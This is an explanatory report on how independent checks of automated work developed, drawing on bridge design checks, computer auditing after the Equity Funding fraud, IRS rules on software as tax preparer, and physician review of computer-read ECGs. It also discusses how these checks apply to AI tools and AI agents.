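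British Columbia's reviewers look at the overall concept, trace how loads reach the ground, and do calculations on a sample of the structure. If they find signs of trouble, they must look further. This review does not replace the ordinary check of the engineering work, which is more detailed but may be shared by several people, including some who worked on other parts of the same project. Bavaria's checking engineers examine whether the stability calculations are complete and correct, then oversee construction to see that it follows them (FIM Portal).

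The British standard has the strictest requirements for the analysis itself. Checkers must build their own analytical model, and the two teams may not exchange calculation sheets, though they may talk to make sure their results are comparable. The checker must also confirm that the designer transferred the calculations accurately to the drawings. The highway authority agrees the principles of the design in advance but does not review calculations, so it relies on this second analysis. Both teams may work at the same time, which limits the delay, but the client still pays for much of the analysis twice. That expense would be hard to justify for minor structures, and the British standard requires an outside team only for category 3.

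### The same program twice

A checker can do all this with the same software as the designer. The British standard allows but does not require the two teams to use the same method of analysis, and it makes each team responsible for the accuracy of its own programs. Whether such a check is really independent depends on where the mistake is.

Running the program again would expose an altered printout like Aneha's if the checker entered the right loads. Like the second run at a truss company, it would not expose a wrong load copied from the designer's file. To catch that, the checker has to go back to the building's plans. An error in the model, such as the missing braces at Hartford, is harder to catch. Checkers who build their own models have to decide for themselves whether the braces matter. They may notice what the designer missed, or they may make the same simplification because most engineers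 would.

Checking work with the same program helps least when the program's method is at fault. At Sleipner, a second team that divided the tricell wall into similarly large blocks could have calculated a similarly low shear force and reported that the results agreed.

Germany has separate guidance for structural analysis software and for the calculations engineers produce with it. The guideline *EDV-Richtlinie 2001* covers the preparation and checking of computer-based stability calculations. A student handbook from FH Bielefeld (2020), which refers to this guideline, requires printouts to be complete, traceable and reproducible so that an outsider can follow them. For the software, VDI's guideline *Software-based structural analysis* (2019) provides worked examples for verifying programs. These examples can reveal calculation errors in a program, but not whether an engineer has entered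 the wrong structure.

An AI system that drafts a whole design blurs this division because it also chooses the loads, simplifies the structure and picks the details, which are decisions a British check team is supposed to make afresh. Two teams could obey the ban on exchanging calculation sheets and still ask the same AI model the same question. If it left out the braces for one team, it might well leave them out for the other.

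## How did auditors come to test the system and not only the records?

An audit is an independent check, but a large company records millions of transactions a year, so auditors cannot redo every calculation as a British bridge checker does. They examine a sample of the records and now also test the computer systems that produce them, relying on those tests for the transactions they do not examine.

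When companies first moved their bookkeeping onto computers, many auditors worked around the machine. To audit a payroll, for example, an auditor could take 50 time cards, work out the pay by hand, and compare the answers with the printed payroll. This required no knowledge of computers, and it worked as long as the inputs and outputs were on paper and the program treated everyone alike. But if a programmer at a company with 2,000 employees had added a line that doubled his own pay, a random sample of 50 would have had only a 1 in 40 chance of including his time card.

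Auditing through the computer means testing the program itself. The auditor can feed it invented time cards, including some it should reject, such as a 200-hour week or an employee number that does not exist. The auditor can also read the program, or use separate software to recalculate the whole payroll. A full recalculation would catch a dishonest programmer, but the invented cards probably wouldn't, so the auditor also needs to know who could change the program and whether anyone else looked at the changes.

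### Equity Funding

Equity Funding Corporation of America, a financial company in Los Angeles, went bankrupt in April 1973 after it emerged that most of its life insurance policies did not exist. It sold an unusual package in which customers bought mutual fund shares, borrowed against them and spent the loan on life insurance. Touche Ross audited the company after the fraud came out. Grosman (1976), a member of that firm, writes in *How to audit a known fraud* that managers were inflating the company's income before it went public in 1964. At first they didn't need a computer, because one false bookkeeping entry a month or a quarter was enough.

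In 1969 Equity Funding began inventing insurance policies and selling them to other insurers, a practice called reinsurance that is normal when the policies are real. The AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) explains why the fraud had to keep growing. For every $100 of first-year premium, the reinsurer paid Equity Funding about $80 in cash. From the second year, Equity Funding had to pass on most of the premium, about 90 per cent according to Flory and Cooper's *Equity Funding* (1976), but invented customers paid nothing. To raise that $90, it had to invent more than $110 of new premiums, which meant a larger payment a year later. By the end of 1972, about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of insurance on its books was fictitious.

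Inventing policies on this scale took a great deal of paperwork, which the computer made manageable. Staff used it to spread the false policies across the year. Secret codes marked these policies so that special programs could leave them out of selected printouts. For the 1972 audit, staff also printed a false list of customer loans. They repeated the genuine loans until the total matched the company's ledger, and hid the repetition by leaving out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. If the auditors picked the same loan twice, staff fetched the file of another loan with the same balance and the same last three digits, or forged one.

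Other deceptions needed no computer. To convince auditors that $24 million of nonexistent bonds were real, managers rented an office in Chicago under a name close to that of a real bank, so that the auditors' letter asking the bank to confirm the bonds would arrive there. The auditors forgot to post the letter, and for several days the managers feared that it had gone to the real bank. When it arrived, one of them apparently signed the confirmation and sent it back. A former employee, not the annual audits, exposed the fraud by telling an insurance regulator and a financial analyst.

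Many people called this a computer fraud, but the AICPA's committee preferred "computer-assisted fraud" because the main falsifications were bookkeeping entries prepared by hand. The committee concluded that ordinary audit procedures, properly applied, would probably have exposed the fraud without any special knowledge of computers, and it recommended no new standards for computer records. The audit after the collapse supports the committee's conclusion. Touche Ross found that the ledger showed about $108 million of customer loans, while the detailed computer file added up to only $43 million. An auditor who had produced a full list from that file, with names and complete loan numbers, would have found $65 million missing.

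The committee had reason to be lenient because it belonged to the profession whose standards it was judging. The AICPA had not asked it to assess the company's own auditors, three of whom a jury convicted in May 1975. Its advice also relied on computer skills more than the committee acknowledged in its conclusion. An auditor who used the client's program to print the list of loans would first have to review and test that program, which is auditing through the computer. Few firms had moved toward this. In November 1973, eight months after the news broke, Flory and Cooper asked accounting firms whether the case had changed how they audited computerised accounts. Of the 105 that replied, 3 per cent had made formal changes.

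The AICPA had meanwhile issued a standard, *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control* (1974). EDP stands for electronic data processing, and internal controls are the routines a company uses to prevent or catch errors and fraud in its accounts. Auditors already had to study these controls, and the standard extended that duty to computer systems. It separated general controls, which cover a whole computer installation, from application controls, which cover one task such as payroll. At Equity Funding, people from outside the computer department could use its machines, programs and files, which is a failure of general controls.

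By 1979 GAO, the federal government's audit office, wanted auditors of public bodies to review the design of new systems as well, although it recognised that outside auditors might need a separate engagement to do so. In 1984 the AICPA replaced the computer standard with amendments to its ordinary ones, because it saw the computer as one of many features of a client's business. It returned to the subject in April 2001 with *Effect of information technology on the auditor's consideration of internal control* (2001). By then electronic records had replaced paper ones, as the Journal of Accountancy explained, so an auditor working around the computer often had nothing left to compare.

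### Relying on one test for a whole year

Suppose a company pays 200,000 supplier invoices a year. Before each payment, a program compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. It blocks the payment if the invoiced quantity is higher than the warehouse received or the price is more than 2 per cent above the order. If clerks did this by hand, an auditor would commonly test a few dozen of their decisions, because people get tired and make exceptions. A program applies the same rule every time, so the auditor needs to test each kind of case only once.

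The company has ordered 100 valves at $50 each, and all 100 have arrived. The auditor puts through these invoices:

| Test invoice | Correct result |
|---|---|
| 100 valves at $50 | Pay |
| 100 valves at $52, which is 4 per cent too high | Block |
| 110 valves at $50, when only 100 arrived | Block |
| 100 valves at $50, with no purchase order | Block |
| The first invoice again | Block |

If all five results are correct on 10 March, the auditor knows that the program worked that day. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a listed company's financial controls, requires an auditor who wants to rely on a control and check the transactions less to have evidence that the control worked throughout the period of reliance. The auditor cannot infer this from a lack of errors in the accounts.

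The general controls supply the rest of the evidence. The auditor finds out who has access to the program, and whether any of them could switch it off or force a payment through. The auditor then picks some entries from the log of program changes and checks that somebody requested, tested and approved each change, and that someone other than its programmer put it into use. If these controls are sound and the log shows no change to the matching program, the version that passed in March also ran in January and December. The auditor can then test five invoices and rely on a process that handled 200,000. This is a form of system approval, much like a laboratory's automatic release of routine results.

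Suppose that on 1 September a manager wants to clear a backlog of blocked invoices and has a programmer raise the price tolerance from 2 to 20 per cent. The program will now pay the $52 invoice, $200 more than the company agreed. It works as programmed but no longer protects the company, which AS 2201 treats as a deficiency in design. The March test covered only the old version, which stopped running on 31 August, so the auditor has to test the new version for the last four months. Since it fails, the auditor also has to examine more of the invoices from those months directly. Even after a harmless change, the auditor can't rely on the March test until they have examined the change, because they can't otherwise know it was harmless.

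Weak controls over program changes do more damage than a single bad change. If programmers can alter the program without leaving a record, an empty change log is no evidence that the program stayed the same, and the auditor can't tell which version ran on any given day.

If the controls over changes are strong, AS 2201 allows an auditor to conclude that an automated control still works without repeating last year's tests, a practice known as benchmarking. The consulting firm Protiviti (2022) reports that auditors generally repeat the full test about every three years, and that high-risk areas such as revenue typically do not qualify for benchmarking.

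Many companies pay another firm to run their payroll, and the company's auditor cannot simply inspect that firm's programs. Instead, the auditor usually relies on a report by a second auditor who has tested the payroll firm's controls over a stated period. The company's auditor has to consider whether the period, tests and results provide enough evidence, and whether the second auditor is competent and independent. If the period covered ends well before the company's financial year does, the company's auditor must also ask what has changed since.

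Auditors who test the system still need to test the records. At listed companies, they must do some direct work on every significant part of the accounts, however good the controls look. If a warehouse clerk records a delivery that never came, a matching program that works perfectly will still accept the false invoice, just as certified software in Japan accepted Aneha's false loads. Senior managers can also override controls or conspire to get around them, as they did at Equity Funding.

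### When software checks every transaction

Software also lets auditors go back to the records and read all of them. In a release dated 12 June 2024, the PCAOB amended two standards to address what it calls technology-assisted analysis (PCAOB, 2024). The amendments apply to audits of 2026 accounts. According to Deloitte's *PCAOB Clarifies Requirements Related to Use of Technology-Assisted Analysis* (2024), they are meant to reduce the risk that auditors who use such software sign an opinion without enough evidence.

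Checking every transaction can produce more exceptions than auditors want to follow up. Suppose the auditor's software compares all 200,000 payments with the orders and deliveries, and flags 1,400 as too high. Under the amended rules, the auditor must investigate these items and decide whether they point, singly or together, to errors in the accounts or weaknesses in the controls. Perhaps 1,310 are freight charges that the company properly pays without an order. The auditor needs evidence for that explanation, even if it sounds likely.

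The other 90 are overpayments of about $200 each, all after 1 September. They total $18,000, which is trivial for a company of this size, but the dates show that somebody changed the matching program. The auditor can therefore no longer rely on it for the rest of the year.

The amendments also cover information that comes from outside the company but reaches the auditor through it, such as an electronic bank statement. Auditors can test whether anyone has altered the information, or test the company's controls over receiving, keeping and processing it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis*. Testing for alterations would have made it harder for the managers of Equity Funding, who forged bank documents, to deceive their auditors. The SEC's approval order, published in the Federal Register, adds that an auditor who uses one procedure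 for two purposes should achieve both. For example, using software to pick out risky payments does not by itself test whether those payments are correct.

### What regulators have said about AI

The 2024 amendments do not specifically cover AI. Svetlana Gadzhieva, writing for the California accountants' society CalCPA, reports that firms mostly believe the existing standards let them use AI, but that the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this.

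PCAOB staff asked mainly the larger audit firms about generative AI, the kind that writes text, and published the answers in 2024. Some firms let employees use it for administrative documents, first drafts of memos and research into accounting rules. Some of the companies they audit were also using it for simple repetitive work such as reconciling accounts. PCAOB staff expect supervisors to review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other work, according to the accounting news site Going Concern. The PCAOB staff are also researching whether technology-based tools call for new guidance or changes to the standards.

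In November 2025 the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, warned that AI can make fraud easier and may weaken auditors' scepticism, and the board's speakers wanted a "human-in-the-lead", according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB SEIAG Meeting Highlights* (2025). One board member, who was more worried about the regulator, called for guidance on how to validate and document AI models in a speech for the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025). The member argued that without it, firms might go back to less effective manual methods because they knew those would satisfy inspectors.

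Inspectors have already faulted some uses of AI. Gadzhieva describes firms that used it to pick out unusual bookkeeping entries but did not record how they had calibrated it, what data it used or how they dealt with false alarms. Failing to record this counts as a deficiency even if the AI picked the right entries. The requirement is reasonable, because without those records a later reviewer can't tell whether the firm chose its threshold well or raised it until the list of exceptions was short enough. But one board member has warned that if inspectors go too far, AI could become more expensive to defend than manual sampling.

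In 2026, under a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB asked for public comments on its plan for 2026 to 2030, including how its standards should address AI. It is also setting up a formal process for firms to raise new questions about AI. EY (2026), one of the four largest audit firms, replied in May and listed a more modern inspection programme as one of its three priorities.

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Reporting Council published guidance in June 2025 on documenting the use of AI in an audit, with a worked example. It also reviewed the six largest firms and found that they did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. Without such monitoring, a firm has little basis for crediting AI when its results improve.

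### EY's inspection results

EY has claimed that credit. Each year PCAOB inspectors review parts of some of the firm's audits and count those with serious deficiencies, where the auditors had too little evidence for their opinion. These deficiencies are far milder than the failures at BF Borgers, a firm that the SEC shut down in 2024. The inspectors found them in 22 of 59 EY audits in 2023, 18 of 64 (28 per cent) in 2024 and 3 of 64 (5 per cent) in 2025, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026). Much of the improvement was in the work described above. The number of audits with insufficient tests of the controls that the auditors had selected fell from 13 in 2024 to two in 2025.

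EY attributes this to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including more use of AI and data analysis, but the inspectors did not test that explanation. Richard Jackson, a technology executive at EY, told CFO Dive that the investment included "traditional AI", and that generative AI and AI agents arrived too late to affect the result. EY also standardised its methods, cut unnecessary steps and spent more on training and pay, and no one has separated the effects of these changes. A large effect from technology is unlikely, because EY launched the programme in 2024 and the audits inspected in 2025 were mostly of 2024 accounts.

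EY's competitors improved too. The table's rates come from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

All six firms might have invested well at the same time, but they also share a regulator that has changed. Over the past year or so, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that a fall as large as EY's would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. It suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings,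 because the four largest firms' reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date. The post says this is speculation, since the process is confidential.

EY's *A message from our leadership* is evidence against late interference as the main cause. In it, the firm already expected a rate below 10 per cent, and it described AI tools as still to come in 2026. If the message dates from before 2026, the low count came before the new board members took office in February. Changes to the draft report could then explain a few missing findings but not the whole fall.

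The choice of audits could also affect the results. Inspectors pick most audits because they look risky, and the PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year. Among the EY audits picked for risk, 19 of 43 had serious deficiencies in 2023, 17 of 48 in 2024 and 3 of 48 in 2025. Among those picked at random or for a special topic, the number fell from 3 of 16 to 1 of 16 and then to none. Almost all of the fall in 2025 came from audits that inspectors had selected by their own judgement. Either better auditing of difficult clients or inspectors choosing less difficult clients would produce this pattern. The published figures don't show which happened, so they are weak evidence about the effect of any technology.

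### Can an auditor test a model whose answers vary?

The test with five invoices relies on the matching program giving the same answer to the same invoice every time and following a rule simple enough for the auditor to list the kinds of cases. A company might replace the program with a language model that reads the invoice, the order and the delivery note and decides whether to pay. The model can give different answers to the same documents, so one correct answer doesn't show that it will answer correctly the next time.

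The auditor can still test the model as one would test a clerk, by checking a random sample of its decisions. If the model makes the wrong decision on a fraction p of invoices, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5 per cent, it would pass five tests about 77 per cent of the time. The auditor needs 59 tests without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, a model that handles 200,000 invoices a year would still make about 2,000 wrong decisions.

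Developers can often make a model give the same answer to the same input, but the auditor still has no rule to read. A supplier's unusual layout or a note in the margin might change the decision for reasons that nobody listed in advance. Testing the model on a random sample of real invoices shows how often it errs on ordinary ones, but reveals much less about rare or deliberately misleading ones, which matter most for fraud.

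Controls over changes matter even more with a model, and they are harder to apply. A new version of the model and a new wording of its instructions both count as changes. If an outside company runs the model, that company may update it without telling customers, so the auditor needs evidence of what changed and when, as with an outsourced payroll. Benchmarking for three years would make little sense for a model that its supplier replaces every few months.

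For invoices, the company can avoid most of this by letting the model read the documents and keeping the old program to compare the numbers. The auditor can then keep relying on the program, at least for the comparison, and treat the model's readings like figures typed in by a clerk, which may contain errors. The program would usually block a misread invoice because it wouldn't match the order and delivery note. When a model judges whether a customer is likely to pay its debts, or whether a contract contains a hidden loan, the company has no second figure to compare, so the auditor has to form an opinion on each judgement in a sample.

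## Who counts as the preparer when software does the accounts or the tax return?

Most small American companies have no audit, but an outside accountant often prepares their accounts and tax returns and takes on certain duties by doing so. As software took over the work, it became harder to say who had prepared a document. The IRS asked who had decided the tax questions, and in 1985 concluded that a software company could be a preparer. The accounting profession stopped trying to answer the question in 2014, and now bases an accountant's duties on what the accountant agreed to do.

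### Paid preparers

Under federal law, a tax return preparer is anyone who is paid to prepare all or a substantial part of a return, or who employs people to do so. Typing, copying and other mechanical help do not count. The Treasury Department's regulation *Tax return preparer* applies this definition regardless of a person's qualifications, and it includes people who only give advice on an entry, if the entry is large enough. One return can therefore have several preparers, but only the individual with "primary responsibility for the overall substantive accuracy" of the return signs it.

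According to the IRS's *Preparer and Promoter Penalties* (2024), a preparer whose unreasonable position leads a client to report too little tax owes $1,000 or half the fee, whichever is more. For wilful or reckless conduct, the penalty is $5,000 or 75 per cent of the fee, whichever is more. The penalty for failing to sign is $50 per return before adjustment for inflation. The IRS can waive the penalty for an unreasonable position if the preparer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. An isolated error generally qualifies, but the same error repeated on many returns, as happens with a faulty program, does not.

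### The 1985 rulings

A revenue ruling is the IRS's published view of how the law applies to a set of facts. In 1985, the IRS issued three of them together on computer services.

In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 85-187* (1985), a tax practitioner interviewed a client, decided which items were income and which were deductible, and sent a worksheet to a computer firm. The firm's staff typed in the figures, its program completed the return, and the practitioner signed it. The firm had not updated the program for a 1982 change in the law, which required businesses to subtract half of a certain tax credit from the cost of equipment before depreciating it. If a machine cost $100,000 and earned a $10,000 credit, the owner could depreciate only $95,000, but the program would have used the full $100,000.

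The IRS held that the computer firm was a preparer because its program went beyond mechanical help and determined how the law applied. The practitioner was also a preparer, and was right to sign the return because they had primary responsibility for all of it. The firm did not have to sign, but it could face a penalty for the understated tax.

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 85-189* (1985) applied the same reasoning to a company that sold a program with the same error to taxpayers, who used it on their own. The IRS treated the company as a preparer because it had put substantive tax instructions into the program, even though nobody there had seen the customer's return. The company could therefore face the penalty for understated tax. The IRS excused it from signing returns, supplying copies and keeping lists of customers, because it had no part in the actual preparation.

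The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 85-188* (1985) comes closest to automated bookkeeping. A farmers' credit cooperative sold its members a system that calculated depreciation and turned their records into financial summaries, payroll forms and a completed Schedule F, the tax form for farm income and expenses. Members paid one fee however much of the output they used, and they or another preparer completed the rest of the return. The IRS held that the cooperative was a preparer only if Schedule F made up a substantial portion of the member's return. An employee who helped members enter their data was also a preparer of such a return if the employee decided which costs were deductible.

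The IRS does not appear to have withdrawn any of these rulings. An older IRS penalty manual cited all three by number, while the 2024 edition refers only to "various revenue rulings". The Treasury rewrote the regulation in 2008 but kept the clause that the ruling on software sellers relied on. That clause covers anyone whose information and advice make completing the return "largely a mechanical or clerical matter".

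The 1985 conclusions about who is a preparer probably still hold, but the penalties and some related rules have changed. The lesser penalty, which applied to negligence in 1985, now applies to unreasonable positions. Payroll tax returns, which the cooperative could ignore, now count. The Treasury Department also exempts preparers who do not sign from responsibility for entries that total less than $10,000, or that total less than $400,000 and also less than 20 per cent of the taxpayer's income.

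### Taxpayers who blamed their software

A taxpayer who reports too little tax can also face a penalty, but can avoid it by showing reasonable cause and good faith. Many taxpayers have blamed their software in Tax Court. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the court answered that tax software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it", and judges have quoted the line since.

*Lam* (2010) is one of the best-known cases. Ms Lam had repeatedly confused capital gains and losses with ordinary income and expenses while using TurboTax, and she compared herself to Timothy Geithner, then Treasury Secretary, who had also made mistakes with the program (TaxProf Blog (2010)). The Tax Court accepted that the errors were honest but upheld the penalties because the couple had not asked a professional or looked at the IRS's instructions. It also acknowledged *Thompson*, a 2007 case in which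 it had found a taxpayer's use of software reasonable. In *Morales v. Comm'r* (2012), a couple blamed TurboTax for a homebuyer's credit they were not entitled to, and the Tax Court repeated the line from *Bunney*.

The Tax Court went the other way in *Olsen v. Comm'r*. A husband had left his wife's interest income off their return while copying figures from a form into the program, and the court excused this as an isolated transcription error. The decision has no value as precedent, and Marr (2013) called it wrong in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*. Anyone hoping to rely on the decision must also have read the finished return. In *Jacobson v. Comm'r*, the Tax Court wrote that relying on software is unreasonable when "even a cursory review" would reveal the mistake. A couple who blamed a feature of their program for an overstated mortgage deduction lost for that reason, according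 to Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple's Penalty Defense*. Mock and Shurtz, in *The TurboTax Defense*, urged the Treasury to issue rules on when the defence should succeed.

In most of these cases the user had entered something wrongly, so they give little guidance on a taxpayer who enters everything correctly into a program that applies last year's law, as happened in the 1985 ruling on software sellers. AI that sorts bank transactions makes errors by the program more likely, because the user no longer chooses the categories. Those errors would also be harder to find by reading the return. If the software counted a $9,000 family holiday as supplies, the return would show only the total for supplies, and no one would see the holiday without going through the transactions.

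### What tax professionals may rely on

In May 2023 the AICPA adopted a standard on relying on tools, effective January 2024. Its tax standards bind its members, and many state boards have made some or all of them a condition of the CPA licence. According to The Tax Adviser's *Technology and tax standards*, a member "may reasonably rely on tools" but keeps every other professional obligation. The definition of a tool ranges from reference books to artificial intelligence.

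Members must take reasonable steps to check that the tool suits the job, but they do not have to redo every calculation, since the tool would then save them no work. The article contrasts a spreadsheet's standard functions, which need little checking, with a chatbot's answer to a client's tax question. An accountant who passed on that answer unreviewed would be substituting the chatbot's judgement for her own. She should review it as she would another person's work, checking the logic, the facts and whether the cited sources exist. The Tax Adviser's *SSTS 1.4* recommends asking how quickly the supplier updates the tool when the law changes, and choosing tools that can return "unknown" over those that always produce an answer. Asking about updates would have exposed the fault in the 1985 programs.

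The IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility, which disciplines tax practitioners, issued its first guidance on generative AI on 24 June 2026. The guidance applied existing conduct rules without adding new ones, according to Syracuse Law Review's *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI*. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* quotes the main instruction, that practitioners "must thoroughly review all AI-created documents" before sending them to a client or the IRS. Practitioners must verify facts, citations and calculations, and their firms need procedures for training staff and vetting outside AI tools. Relying on a system for written advice may be unreasonable if nobody can see how it reached its conclusion. Billing clients for hours that the AI saved may break the rule on fees. The Treasury proposed new rules on technological competence in December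 2024, but Accounting Today reported in 2026 that they were still proposals.

The guidance does not cover a large group of preparers. The conduct rules apply to lawyers, CPAs, enrolled agents (whom the IRS authorises to represent taxpayers) and a few other specialists. A federal appeals court held in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) that preparing returns is not "practice" before the agency, and the IRS's *Drawing the Line* (2026) confirms that the rules do not cover people who only prepare returns, unless they join a voluntary IRS programme. Those who don't join still face the preparer penalties, but have no professional duty to review what an AI system drafts.

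### Small-company accounts

Whether an accountant had to issue a report on a company's accounts used to depend on who prepared them. Under the AICPA's first standard on the subject, SSARS 1 (1978), an accountant who "submitted" a private company's financial statements, that is, prepared them and presented them to management, had to carry out at least a compilation and issue its standard report, which gave no assurance. Readers could see from the report how much responsibility the accountant was taking.

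This worked while accountants typed and bound the statements themselves. Journal of Accountancy's *A bright line in SSARSs* (2014), by members and staff of the committee that replaced the standard, describes how shared online bookkeeping made it hard to apply. An accountant logs in to a client's system and records payroll taxes and depreciation. The client's bookkeeper records the bills and, at the end of the month, prints the financial statements for the owner. The accountant, the bookkeeper or the software might have prepared them, and accountants given the same facts disagreed about which one had.

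The committee first proposed a change in 2012 and withdrew it after reading 92 letters, according to Journal of Accountancy's *How SSARS No. 21 became a standard* (2014). Ten of the letter writers wanted a report whenever an accountant had prepared statements, even in part. The committee thought a clear label on the statements would protect readers well enough. In the next consultation, 74 per cent of respondents agreed that the compilation rules should apply only when a client hires an accountant to do a compilation. Support for a separate standard on preparing statements was lower, at 56 per cent.

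The AICPA issued SSARS 21 in October 2014, and it became compulsory for periods ending on or after 15 December 2015. The compilation rules now apply only when an accountant has agreed to do a compilation, which always requires a report. For clients who only want statements, the standard created a preparation service with no report. The accountant and the client sign a letter setting out the work, and each page of the statements must state that "no assurance is provided". The statements need not name the accountant, who need not consider whether he or she is independent of the client. An accountant who notices a material error must correct it or disclose it in the statements.

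An accountant can no longer end up providing either service without having agreed to it. Someone who has agreed only to make entries in a client's online books is doing bookkeeping, and the preparation standard does not apply to that work (Journal of Accountancy). CAMICO, which insures accountants against liability, advises them to state in their bookkeeping agreements that the work does not include preparing financial statements.

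### An AI agent as bookkeeper and preparer

A self-employed landscaper with an income of $80,000 might pay a monthly fee for an AI agent that sorts her bank transactions, works out depreciation, prints monthly statements and drafts her tax return.

If the agent only calculated $12,000 of depreciation for the return, its supplier would probably not be a preparer, because that amount is below 20 per cent of her income. But the agent also decides which of her payments are business expenses, and these total $170,000, so the supplier is a preparer under the 1985 reasoning. The IRS's test for software sellers was whether the company had put tax instructions into the program, and the supplier could object that a language model may have learned tax law from its training data without anyone writing a rule. That objection is weak, because the IRS also relied on the fact that the program made substantive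 decisions. The 2026 guidance describes generative AI as capable of "discretionary decisions", which is hard to reconcile with calling its help mechanical.

If a CPA reviews and signs the return, the arrangement resembles the one with the computer firm in 1985. She has primary responsibility, and the supplier may share the penalty for an error. If the landscaper files without a CPA, it is less clear who should sign. The IRS excused the software seller because its customer had entered the figures without help. A supplier whose agent picks the figures out of a bank account, on the supplier's own computers, has a much weaker argument that it took no part in preparing the return. But the regulation requires the signer to be an individual, and it may be that nobody at the supplier knows anything about the return.

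The accounting test is easier to apply. If the CPA has agreed to prepare the monthly statements, each page must carry the warning, whether she or the agent did the work. A bank lending to the landscaper could not tell from the warning whether the CPA had read the figures. If she has agreed only to keep the books, SSARS 21 requires no warning, even though the agent prints the same statements from the same entries. The supplier doesn't need the warning either if it sells the service without an accountant, because the standard applies to accountants and state law generally lets anyone do bookkeeping.

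The two tests can therefore treat the same mistake differently. If the agent records the landscaper's new kitchen as a business expense, her profit will be too low in both the tax return and the statements. The CPA who signs the return is responsible for the deduction and may owe a penalty. If the CPA's agreement covers only bookkeeping, she has no duty under SSARS 21 to check the statements that go to the bank.

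## How did medicine supervise machine-read tests?

Accountants who keep a client's books can agree by contract how much they are responsible for, but doctors have had less choice about tests that machines read. Professional bodies and governments generally kept a person reviewing the machine's readings before they reached the patient, and for some tests they also regulated how that person worked. The United States limits how many cervical smears one person may examine in a day, and many breast-screening programmes require two people to read every scan. Electrocardiograms, which computers have read the longest, have no daily limit or two-reader requirement.

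### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. According to Macfarlane and Kennedy's *Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), Hubert Pipberger's laboratory at a veterans' hospital in Washington began work on computer analysis of ECGs in 1957. A Glasgow hospital was using a small computer for routine reports by about 1971. Most ECG machines now on sale can print an interpretation beside the trace.

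*Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a joint statement by three American heart organisations, describes computer analysis of an electrocardiogram in five steps. First, the program records the signal and filters out noise, such as the slow drift that breathing causes. Second, it finds the heartbeats, separates the usual ones from the unusual ones, and builds a typical beat for each of the 12 leads, which are different electrical views of the heart. Third, it marks where each wave starts and stops. Fourth, it measures the heights and intervals. Fifth, it converts those measurements into a diagnosis.

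ECG programs reach a diagnosis in one of two ways. Some apply rules like those cardiologists use, such as whether a particular wave is taller than 1.5 millivolts. Others calculate probabilities from statistics. A European project tested both kinds on 1,220 patients with documented diagnoses, and compared the programs' results with those diagnoses and with the opinions of eight cardiologists. Macfarlane and Kennedy report that the rule-based programs agreed better with the cardiologists, while the statistical ones agreed better with the documented diagnoses. A cardiologist who overrules a program is therefore not always right. For example, a patient with high blood pressure can have thickened heart muscle but a normal-looking ECG. If a statistical program correctly reported the thickening, the doctor checking it would think the program was mistaken.

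Even so, the programs made enough mistakes to justify the check. The first comparison, in 1976, put their accuracy at 80 per cent and recommended that an experienced doctor reread each result, according to *Automated ECG Report as a Factor in the Clinical Decision Pathway*. Nearly thirty years later, doctors at one New York hospital corrected 13.2 per cent of the computer's statements about heart rhythm in 4,297 consecutive ECGs (NewYork-Presbyterian, 2005). Almost half of the errors were in the 343 patients with pacemakers. By those figures, the computer was wrong about roughly three in four of the pacemaker patients and only 8 per cent of the others. Pacemaker pulses usually last less than half a millisecond, so a machine that samples the signal at the ordinary rate can miss them.

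Kligfield and colleagues also noted that different manufacturers' systems could measure the same ECG differently enough to change the diagnosis. They acknowledged that the programs were improving but still concluded that a physician must read over and confirm every computer interpretation. Another review, *Computer Interpreted Electrocardiograms* (2017), called confirmation by an experienced reader essential.

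Recent results have not weakened the case. For *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025), Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues had two cardiologists read the ECGs of 526 Polish patients without seeing the conclusions of the one machine model being tested. The machine was wrong in about 39 per cent of cases, and it missed real abnormalities about as often as it reported false ones. Two of the five errors illustrated in the paper again involved pacemaker rhythms. The error rate is not directly comparable with New York's, which was far lower, because the Polish study counted mistakes of every kind, not only those about rhythm. It also did not separate dangerous errors from trivial ones.

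A professional statement cannot compel a doctor to read anything, but Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, has more influence because it pays for care. *Electrocardiographic Services* (2004), a coverage rule from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, covers the review and interpretation of ECGs "only by a physician". It covers computer analysis on the same conditions as any other ECG service.

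Under its claims manual, CMS pays separately for an "interpretation and report" of an emergency patient's test but not for a "review". A doctor who writes "EKG-normal" in the notes has only reviewed the test, and the general fee for seeing the patient already covers that. To earn the separate fee, the doctor needs a written report like a specialist's, which should address the findings, the relevant clinical issues and any earlier results available for comparison. Priority Health, a private insurer, makes the same distinction in *ECG interpretation*.

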